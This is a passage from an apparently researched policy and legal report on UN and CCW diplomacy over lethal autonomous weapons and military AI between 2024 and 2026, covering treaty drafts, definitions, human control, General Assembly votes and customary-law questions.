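The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft he revised as delegations commented. It covered the characterisation of the weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. Some of its language was firm. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) provides that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous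 weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except for the few an army might need for training or to develop countermeasures.

Support for turning the draft into an instrument grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them CCW parties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 in September, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a majority.

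### What the experts adopted in September 2026

During the group's final session, the chair suspended the meeting on Friday 4 September, told delegates to "stop the clock" and called them back for the evening. They adopted the final report in the early hours of Saturday, though it is officially dated Friday.

In den Bosch presented the result a few days later to a committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference, according to the United Nations' transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements include the first characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems on which the group had reached consensus. They affirm that IHL applies and set out related prohibitions and regulations. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and describe how people exercise both. They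 also list measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people must be able to understand its use and expected effects. The last part covers responsibility and accountability.

Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported text. The consensus version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law (IHL), whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. The elements therefore offer little guidance on police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime, which human rights law governs.

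The draft that the chair circulated on 3 September omitted a paragraph that, according to Austria, had dealt with manufacturing. The paragraph was apparently based on the December ban on making or transferring unlawful weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implies a treaty. He could not write "should" either, since a softer verb might weaken duties that states already have. So he removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text.

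The elements therefore restrict the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but they do not restrict building them. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons under Article 36, as explained in the previous section, so this gap matters most for states outside the Protocol.

Governments also sought to limit the text's legal weight. Portugal told the group that it was neither negotiating a treaty nor developing new law, and France called the text a compilation of elements for a possible instrument. Türkiye went furthest. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said for the record that the elements create no new obligations. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as restating existing duties, and only for states that already have them. It added that joining the consensus did not mean accepting these formulations as settled customary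 law.

The last point is important to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. The statement also makes it harder to treat the September elements as an agreed interpretation of existing treaties, at least where they concern legal reviews and other duties set out in the Protocol. The 2019 principle that IHL applies to autonomous weapons is easier to treat as agreed, since even Russia and the United States repeat it.

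The elements also leave technical questions unanswered. France listed legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, and testing standards. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to consider when and how states should review modifications. Armenia had wanted provisions on transfers and on weapons acquired by unauthorized users.

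### Which weapons count

Any rule on autonomous weapons applies only to the systems its definition covers, so governments with weapons to protect argued over individual words. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June 2026 draft as describing weapons combined with "functionally integrated" technology that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without further action by the operator. The chair called this a working characterisation, which is looser than a definition and leaves states free to revise it later.

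The text classifies systems by what they can do. Some delegations proposed referring to the purpose of a system's design or to its primary function, but the group did not adopt their proposals. The difference would matter for a gun that normally waits for an operator's approval but can also fire on its own. Its maker could say that autonomous fire was never its main purpose, but that argument fails under a capability test.

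China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which is in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality is an effect of using a weapon rather than a property of the weapon, and that the word could exempt systems that only wound people or destroy objects. As a compromise, the ICRC suggested keeping "lethal" and adding that a system is not excluded merely because it does not kill.

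In the last week, South Korea again tried to narrow the text by proposing to mention lethal force in the opening sentence. Panama objected that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian objects. The ICRC's idea remained in a sub-paragraph, and the chair recorded that any system with the listed capability falls within the characterisation. An anti-radar drone that destroys an unattended antenna therefore counts.

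**"Identify".** India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets. They saw identification as a precondition for selection and feared that omitting it would extend the text to ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others said that selecting a target already includes identifying it. They worried that a separate requirement would leave some systems uncovered. A state might claim, for example, that its weapon only selects and engages targets, because a sensor elsewhere identifies them.

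"Identify" stayed in the text. The phrase "functionally integrated" probably limits the effect of keeping it, because it means the weapon and its supporting components count as one system. A distant sensor that feeds the weapon directly would be part of that system. If a person must approve what the sensor finds, the system is not autonomous.

The text excludes a system that attacks only a specific target or a **"specific group of targets"** that people have chosen. Supporters of this exclusion had in mind "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target after launch. Brazil, Ireland and Pakistan saw a loophole. Ireland argued that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Bangladesh, Panama and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had picked each one.

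The chair kept his wording and stated for the record what it meant. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category of targets from which the system chooses does not qualify. If an officer sees four tanks at a crossroads and sends a drone to destroy them, the drone falls outside the characterisation, but it falls inside if she sends it to patrol a valley for an hour and destroy any tank it finds. The first case is less clear if the drone arrives forty minutes later and different tanks are at the crossroads, which was Ireland's concern.

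### Is human control already a legal duty?

For years, campaigners and many governments demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Others thought the phrase implied constant supervision and spoke instead of human involvement that varies with the situation. In 2025 most states accepted the chair's compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". They liked having both nouns because control concerns what a person can do to the weapon, while judgment concerns the decisions the law requires of that person.

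States still disagreed about what human control and judgement meant. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) already requires both, although no treaty says so explicitly. The United States argued that both are useful guidance on how to comply with IHL but are not legally required. India and Israel had reservations about the term and asked whether it would require human control during design and deployment as well as use.

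The argument that the law already requires human control over weapons starts from the rules on attacks in Additional Protocol I, which are addressed to the people who plan and decide on them. If nobody can foresee or influence what a weapon does, nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians or call the attack off.

There is also a reasonable argument for the American position. The rules require results, such as attacking only military objectives and taking feasible precautions, without prescribing the means. A ship's defensive gun may have to destroy an incoming missile faster than a sailor could approve the shot. If the gun reliably fires only at missiles, it is hard to say which rule it breaks. The ICRC's side can answer that people still control such a gun because they decide where and when to switch it on. Both sides might then approve the same gun for different reasons.

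Whether human control is already a legal duty matters most when a state fields a weapon that nobody can adequately control. If it is a duty, that state violates IHL whether or not it joins a new treaty. If control is only good practice, the lack of it is not itself a violation without a new rule, and a critic must show that the weapon made a particular attack unlawful. This is awkward for both sides, because those who find the duty in existing law weaken their case for a new treaty, while the United States strengthens that case by denying the duty.

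The September text does not resolve the dispute. Human Rights Watch welcomes it for affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The United States praised the group for explaining the "necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance". Both can be right if states need control in order to comply with the law, but that leaves open whether a state breaks the law simply by doing without it. Türkiye read the text as setting no standard beyond existing IHL and not requiring constant, direct control. Russia would still let each state decide what form control takes.

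The compromise omits the word "meaningful", and the order of the remaining words may matter. The American and Turkish delegates both spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgment. A government could therefore argue that technical limits built into the weapon supply some of the control. But those limits are also human decisions if engineers and commanders set them in advance.

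### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023, starting with resolutions that Austria and a varied group of other states sponsored.

| Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
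| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the CCW elements |
| First Committee text, October 2026 | 163 | | | Negotiation of an instrument |

Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) reports that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no in the 2024 vote. The United States voted yes. In May 2025, 96 states attended the consultations that followed, the UN's first mandated meeting in New York on the subject. Delegates could discuss questions that the CCW tends to leave aside, such as police use and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

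In December 2025 the United States changed its vote to no on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, while China, Iran, Poland, Türkiye and three others abstained. India, which voted against the 2023 resolution, was in neither group.

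The resolution's text does little to explain the American change. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) calls on CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations" and only notes the Secretary-General's appeals for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the resolution "a modest approach". On the same day, the United States opposed resolutions on military AI in general and on AI in nuclear command, so its objection seems to extend to Assembly action on military AI as a whole. Nine months later, it joined the consensus in Geneva.

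Unlike the Geneva text, the resolution affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons alongside IHL. Most of its own requests and concerns also refer to "autonomous weapons systems", without the word "lethal".

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC describes the text as a call by those states to negotiate an instrument, which is a firmer request than the one in 2025. The call went to a conference in Geneva a month later, where one objection was enough to defeat it.

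### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing, and Panama had doubted that a group repeating ten years of debate was worth its cost.

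Russia led the opposition. In September it had repeated its view that new restrictions are unnecessary. On the first day of the conference, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which pushed the talks into an informal format. On Thursday it repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

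The United States was also reluctant, and proposed spreading any negotiations over five years, while the ICRC wanted them finished in one. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, relays diplomats' view that the Americans looked for a formula everyone could accept while Russia obstructed in bad faith.

Military powers were divided. Antena 3 reports that China and Iran, which had both abstained in New York in 2025, expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the arms developers that preferred a non-binding text. France, however, had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and during the conference it sought support for an instrument that mixed binding and non-binding provisions.

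On 21 November, the parties asked the GGE to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 2028. According to Anews, the group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", and that the discussions would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on Swiss radio and television, gives the substitute verb as "develop" rather than "elaborate", probably because of translation.

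The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The choice of verb may matter less than campaigners fear. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the resulting treaty. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW parties named only an instrument, so a political declaration would also satisfy the CCW mandate.

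The mandate also leaves open the hardest questions about the content, including whether to ban weapons that target people and whether to restore the provisions lost in September. Any party can block the final text or the recommendation on its legal form. If the group recommends a protocol, CCW parties will still have to adopt it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. She was disappointed, however, that procedural quarrels had kept the conference from reviewing how parties carry out existing rules. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the campaigner Beatrice Fihn described the outcome as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

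### Consensus and the ways around it

The CCW decides by consensus, so one determined opponent can block a proposal even when a majority of 70 parties supports it. The rule also pulls compromises towards what the most reluctant government will accept, as happened with the September deletions.

Many governments still defend the CCW, including some that want a treaty. India values it because it brings the major military powers together with other states. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but warns against moving the issue elsewhere, because rival processes could deepen the divisions between states. A rule that Russia and the United States accept would also cover far more autonomous weapons than one they reject.

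The CCW's record is less encouraging. Its parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened the rules on mines in 1996. Their only protocol since then, from 2003, mainly requires states to clear unexploded munitions. The claim, repeated by Antena 3, that they have adopted no new weapons law in thirty years is therefore nearly right.

Treaty supporters have a few ways to get around a veto. Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Human Rights Watch counts 70 in favour of negotiations, though some may back them in principle but not vote to force a conference. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the Convention itself, which states concluded by consensus in 1980. Supporters may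 therefore be able to use Article 8 to start negotiations, but the final text could still be vetoed.

The General Assembly can launch treaty negotiations by vote. It can also adopt a text that failed to reach consensus elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty's adoption at a conference that required consensus. Within days its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. States could do the same if the GGE had a nearly complete draft in 2028 and one or two parties refused it. For now, most states regard the Assembly as a supplement to the Geneva talks.

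States can also negotiate outside the UN. When the 1996 CCW rules on mines fell short of a ban, Canada invited willing governments to draft one, and they signed the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention in December 1997. A similar effort led by Norway produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. Because only willing governments took part, they could agree on strict prohibitions quickly. China, India, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and in 2025 several European states that feared Russia moved to leave the mine ban.

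An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way would probably face the same problem. Landmines were cheap and already in use around the world, so a ban among willing states protected many civilians even without the great powers. Fewer states have the most advanced autonomous weapons, and a treaty without the makers of those weapons would protect fewer people at first. That could change as the technology becomes cheaper and armed groups obtain it. China is another concern for supporters, because it has shown some openness to a CCW protocol but might not join talks outside the CCW.

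## What do UN resolutions on military AI ask of states, and can they become law?

A separate series of UN General Assembly resolutions covers military AI other than autonomous weapons, from logistics software to targeting systems like Maven. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor the series, and each resolution is titled "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security". The resolutions ask states to respect existing law, study the effects of military AI and keep discussing it. They do not require any army to change its conduct. But more than 150 states have voted for each one, and votes on that scale can sometimes count as evidence of customary law, which would bind even governments that voted no.

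| Text | Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining | Main new step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 | Assembly, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Secretary-General's report on states' views |
| Resolution 80/58 | Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Three-day meeting in Geneva |
| Third text | First Committee, October 2026 | 171 | | | "Structured dialogue" |

### What the texts affirm, encourage and decide

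Resolution 79/239 covers the whole life cycle of military AI, from pre-design through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. It explicitly excludes civilian AI. A hospital's chatbot is clearly outside its scope, but the boundary is less clear for a model that a company trains for the public and later sells to an air force. The resolution covers the air force's use of that model, but may not cover the company's earlier decisions about training data, even though they affect how the model performs in war.

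Only one paragraph in the operative part, which sets out what the Assembly resolves, uses the verb "affirms". It affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law, applies to "matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. It does not settle which matters each body of law governs. The United States, for example, has long disputed how far human rights treaties bind its forces abroad, and it could vote for the text in 2024 without giving up that position.

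The Assembly mostly "encourages" states to act. It encourages them to pursue national, regional and global efforts to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, to continue assessing its implications for peace and security, and to hold exchanges on its responsible application. None of these paragraphs specifies a result, so a government could satisfy them by publishing a strategy and hosting a workshop. The Assembly uses firmer language when it "resolves to bridge the divides" between countries, but the same paragraph asks states only to share good practices with developing countries "on a voluntary basis".

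The remaining paragraphs are instructions to the UN itself. The Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. These decisions do have legal effect within the UN, because the Secretariat must carry them out.

Human control appears only in the preamble, the part that explains why the Assembly is acting. The Assembly is "mindful" that states need safeguards, including measures related to human judgment and control over the use of force. The same sentence ties these safeguards to each state's "respective obligations", so it adds nothing for a state that denies having such an obligation. The preamble also describes responsible AI as human-centric, accountable, safe, secure, trustworthy and used in compliance with international law. Only the last of these has an established legal test. The resolution does not ask states to review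 new systems, publish error rates or report accidents.

In Resolution 80/58, the Assembly repeated the call for national and global efforts and set up a three-day meeting open to all states, the ICRC, academics, campaigners and companies (quoted in a note to governments from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2026). The Office then had to give the First Committee a "written factual summary". Such a summary records what participants said, so no government had to negotiate or accept its contents.

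### The Secretary-General's report

In June 2025, the Secretary-General published the report that the Assembly had requested. UNODA had received replies from 31 states, the European Union and 18 other organisations by its April deadline. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom all replied, but the United States did not. Egypt was the only African state to reply, and Microsoft was the only company. The replies are therefore useful for understanding the positions of several military powers, but they do not represent the UN's 193 members well.

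States mostly agreed about the opportunities and dangers. They expected AI to speed up intelligence analysis, improve accuracy and take over routine work. They also feared that it would leave commanders less time to decide, cause accidental escalation, lower the threshold for using force and spread to armed groups. Some noted that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that incorporate AI.

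Some states wanted a legally binding framework, while others saw no present need for new legal measures. A middle group thought voluntary norms could later form the basis of legal commitments. Several states rejected even the idea of "norms, rules and principles" of responsible development and use, saying it lacked consensus. Their objection applies to the terms used throughout the Dutch and South Korean project.

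The choice of forum was just as contentious. Some states considered the GGE on autonomous weapons the best place to discuss military AI. Others replied that its mandate is too narrow and that not every state is a party to the CCW. Several proposed an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join and that typically meets over several years. Opponents considered a new process inappropriate for now, or insisted that any process should work by consensus, which would give each of them a veto.

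In his own conclusions, Secretary-General António Guterres called the Assembly's affirmation of international law "an important baseline", but added that important questions about how the law applies remain open. He urged states to examine how civilian AI moves into military use, because developers and armies can easily repurpose the technology. He also encouraged regional groups of states to develop transparency and confidence-building measures. He formally recommended that the Assembly take concrete steps in its next session towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The Assembly responded with the three-day meeting.

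### Three days in Geneva

The meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first UN gathering of governments and outside experts devoted to military AI in general. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes presentations on decision-support systems, including targeting systems such as Maven, which US forces had used in Iran only months before. The United States did not attend. Its absence mattered practically as well as politically, because participants discussed Maven without hearing from the government that operates it.

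Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement, and that AI errors could kill civilians or escalate a conflict. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. A ban on AI in targeting would require the United States to abandon Maven and Israel to abandon Lavender, while an exchange of information would leave both in use.

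Participants reached no consensus on any of the proposals, though they largely agreed that further consultations would be useful. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do next.

In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) say the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum, which could bring together the scattered talks on military AI and open them to all states. They expect this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. The June meeting gives some support to both points. Campaigners and governments met there, but the government with the most extensively documented use of AI targeting did not attend.

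### The "structured dialogue" of 2026

The First Committee approved the third text on 30 October 2026. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on a South Korean government website, reports that 171 states supported it, five more than in the Committee's vote a year earlier. Fewer states, 163, supported that autumn's text on autonomous weapons. The third text's main addition is a provision for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

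The phrase suggests a planned series of discussions rather than another single exchange, which would be a step towards the process Guterres recommended. It does not suggest negotiations. A dialogue can end with a chair's summary, and a government can take part for years without accepting any limit on its forces. The sponsors also kept the word "responsible", although several states had rejected the concept in their replies to the Secretary-General.

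The resolution then went to the full Assembly, which was voting on the Committee's texts on 3 December. That day it adopted a Japanese-led text on nuclear disarmament, according to 조's Voice of America report *유엔총회 ‘북한 핵보유국 불인정’ 핵폐기 결의 채택…북중러 반대*. It also adopted a Chinese text on the peaceful uses of technology, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, by 万 and 曹 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Neither report mentions the military AI text. The Assembly has probably adopted it as well, since it adopted more than 60 First Committee texts in a single morning in 2025, but no confirmation or final vote count had been published by 5 December.

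### The Security Council's debates

The Security Council could impose binding duties on every UN member, but it has only held discussions on AI. It first discussed AI formally in July 2023, at a meeting convened by the United Kingdom, and did so again in December 2024, when the United States held the Council presidency. In April 2025 members held an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session in which they can hear outside speakers but cannot adopt decisions.

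South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the Security Council's open debate on 24 September 2025. Guterres told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" and that people must keep authority over life-and-death decisions. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, members worried about military misuse but disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or through national frameworks.

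The Council was more sharply divided when it met a year later. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian trade press article, reports that the American representative rejected global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility" onto international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

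China and the United States can each veto a Security Council decision. China's call for restrictions could become law only if the United States dropped its objection, and an American proposal could pass only if China supported it or abstained. A narrow decision on something both fear, such as terrorists acquiring AI-enabled weapons, seems more plausible than general rules for how armies use AI.

### The American and Russian objections

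The United States voted for the resolution on military AI in 2024 and against it in 2025. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it in 2025, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained from a vote on autonomous weapons the same day as the 2025 vote, but they neither opposed the military AI resolution nor abstained on it.

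In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the American delegation's explanation that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare connects this to President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work.

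The American objection is weak as a description of the resolution, which convenes a meeting, leaves every measure to states and excludes civilian AI, where the companies do most of their business. It is more reasonable as a prediction, because the sponsors want each text to lead to something further, and a three-day exchange became a proposed dialogue within a year. A government that wants no international rules on military AI has a reason to object early, before the talks have their own staff, schedule and supporters.

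Russia's opposition has been more consistent. It voted against the first resolution, as did North Korea, and argues that existing law needs no additions. Russia does not object to every UN text on AI. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on civilian AI that expressly excludes military uses. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to CNews, Western states opposed the resolution mainly because of its provisions on sharing technology.

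The sponsors set out their case before the 2025 vote. In *UNGA 1C80*, the Dutch delegation told the First Committee that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands" and do the opposite in the wrong ones, so states should ensure that it is designed and used responsibly. The Netherlands also described the Geneva exchange as a "shared baseline". According to the UN transcript, the delegate introducing the text stressed that the sponsors had consulted bilaterally, in small groups, within a core group from several regions and in open meetings.

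This answers the complaint that a few states are writing rules for everyone else, but not the American worry about where the talks will lead. The sponsors could hardly promise that the talks will produce no result. Their best reply may be that the United States could shape the outcome by attending, as it did in Geneva when the CCW's experts weakened their text on autonomous weapons to get its agreement.

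### When a vote counts as evidence of law

The International Court of Justice explained how to treat Assembly votes in its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances. Some states argued that it does not, relying partly on a long series of Assembly resolutions that began in 1961 with Resolution 1653. That resolution declared that using nuclear weapons violates the UN Charter.

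The Court accepted that resolutions can provide evidence that a customary rule exists or is emerging. It considered a resolution's content, how states adopted it, and whether they regarded that content as law. It added that a series of resolutions may show the gradual development of *opinio juris* (acceptance as law).

The nuclear resolutions did not pass this test. States had adopted several of them despite substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. Resolution 1653, for example, passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The Court also observed that the Assembly had derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general rules of law. If a specific customary ban had already existed, the Assembly could have cited it. The nuclear powers and many of their allies still relied on deterrence, which the Court saw as an obstacle to a new rule.

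Other resolutions have had more legal influence, and their wording and votes help to explain why:

| Resolution | Vote | What the Assembly stated | Court's later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1514 (1960) | 89 to 0, 9 abstaining | All peoples have the right to self-determination | It declared customary law (2019) |
| 1653 (1961) | 55 to 20, 26 abstaining | Using nuclear weapons violates the Charter | It did not establish *opinio juris* (1996) |
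| 2625 (1970) | No vote | States must refrain from the threat or use of force | States' consent to it showed *opinio juris* (1986) |
| 80/58 (2025) | 167 to 5, 5 abstaining | Existing law applies; states should keep assessing military AI | None |

Judged only by their vote counts, the military AI resolutions look much more like the 1960 self-determination resolution than the nuclear one. But the 1960 resolution stated a definite legal right, while the military AI resolutions mostly offer encouragement.

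Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary international law, a vote can be relevant both to practice and to its acceptance as law. A vote is not enough on its own, because a government may vote for a text for non-legal reasons, such as pleasing an ally or regarding the text as harmless. The Commission's commentary therefore treats the choice of verbs, the level of support and governments' explanations of their votes as important.

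Governments sometimes guard against having their votes read as legal agreement with an entire resolution. Argentina told the Secretary-General that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, and that the reference to the Pact in the preamble of Resolution 79/239 did not imply any commitment by Argentina. A court would have to take such statements into account before treating the whole text as the shared legal opinion of every state that voted for it.

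### Three possible rules

Whether the resolutions are evidence of customary law depends on the rule in question. The easiest rule to establish is that existing international law applies to military AI. The Assembly affirms this in legal language, and opponents of the resolutions accept it, at least for international humanitarian law (IHL). Russia and the United States both say that IHL already governs such systems. In its 1996 opinion, the Court held that IHL applies to all kinds of weapons, including future ones.

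This rule does not depend on the resolutions, however. A commander who uses Maven would have to verify targets even if the Assembly had never voted. The votes make it harder for a government to claim an exception for AI later, but the resolutions do not specify how much verification is enough.

A rule that people must keep judgement and control over the use of force would change more. The resolutions provide little support for it, since they mention control only in a preamble and with qualifications. States that replied to the Secretary-General were also divided. Many stressed human control and responsibility, while others considered concepts such as "meaningful human control" insufficiently defined or feared they would restrict legitimate research.

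State practice offers somewhat more support, because officers in both the United States and Israel formally approve the targets that software proposes. But an army may require human approval because it distrusts the software or because its own policy demands it, and neither reason helps create customary law. A defence ministry would have to say that the law requires human approval, and the American government says it does not.

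The resolutions are weakest as evidence for a duty to develop and use military AI "responsibly". The Assembly describes responsibility through a list of desirable qualities, so a state could hardly know what it must do to comply. The Assembly also makes clear that any cooperation it asks for is voluntary. States that want such a duty in customary law would first have to break it into specific obligations, such as testing a system in conditions like those where they plan to use it.

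### Whose practice counts most

A practice can be general without every state taking part. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969, the International Court of Justice found that a treaty's method for dividing the seabed had not become custom and so did not bind West Germany, which had not ratified the treaty. For a treaty rule to become custom, state practice would need to be extensive and virtually uniform, including among "States whose interests are specially affected".

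Governments disagree about which states count as "specially affected" when the subject is weapons. In 2006 the United States criticised an ICRC study of customary humanitarian law for giving equal weight to the practice of states with little experience of war and those with much more. On this view, the conduct of the leading users of military AI should weigh heavily. The International Law Commission cautions that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's relative power. In his dissent to the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued that, for a weapon that could destroy all states, the test of which states are specially affected depends on the consequences of its use and not on who owns it.

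The American approach gives particular weight to states such as Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. In the Russia-Ukraine war, AI takes control of many drones for the last 500 metres of their approach. Israel, Russia and the United States all voted against Resolution 80/58, so a court that gave their practice special weight would find it very hard to derive any new limit from that vote.

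If Judge Shahabuddeen's approach extends to weapons that cannot destroy the world, it would also give weight to the places where armies use those weapons. In Sudan, drone strikes, some of them semi-autonomous, caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Sudan did not vote against Resolution 80/58 or abstain. Iran abstained, less than three months before the United States began to strike it using Maven. Palestine, where Israel has used Lavender, is an observer state without a vote in the Assembly. The voting record therefore doesn't fully reflect the views of affected populations either.

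The argument about special status is less decisive than it looks because the resolutions contain so little that states would have to put into practice. Even if the United States and Russia had voted yes, armies could have kept using AI in the same ways. The leading military powers all use AI for targeting and treat this as lawful in principle. If that practice shows anything about customary law, it shows that states have not accepted a general ban on AI in targeting.

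Secrecy is a further problem. The Commission's commentary explains that practice can contribute to custom only if other states know about it. Armies usually classify their error rates, review procedures and rules for approving targets, so even careful conduct contributes little to custom. A government that published its rules and said it considered them legally binding would contribute more than another UN resolution would.

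### What opponents would have to do

If a customary rule on human control began to form and Russia and the United States claimed exemption as persistent objectors, Russia would have a fairly strong record to support its claim. It has rejected new restrictions, disputed the concept of meaningful human control and voted against the series of resolutions from the start.

The United States supported the text in 2024. Its 2025 explanation objected to a governance regime, not to a legal rule about how armies use AI, and objecting to talks is not clearly the same as objecting to a rule. Its statements in the CCW talks that human control is not a separate legal duty would be much stronger evidence that it objected to a rule, if later governments repeated them.

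States could still give later resolutions more legal weight. The Assembly would have to state a specific duty, describe it as existing law and adopt the resolution without opposition from the main users of military AI. Governments would then have to act on the duty and say they did so because the law required it. The "structured dialogue" could help with the wording, but it cannot replace state practice.

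A non-binding Assembly text on a new technology has quickly become law before. In 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, and many of those principles became binding on the parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty, partly because each feared what the other might put into orbit. On military AI, the United States and Russia have so far agreed mainly in voting against Assembly resolutions.

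## Must humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons?

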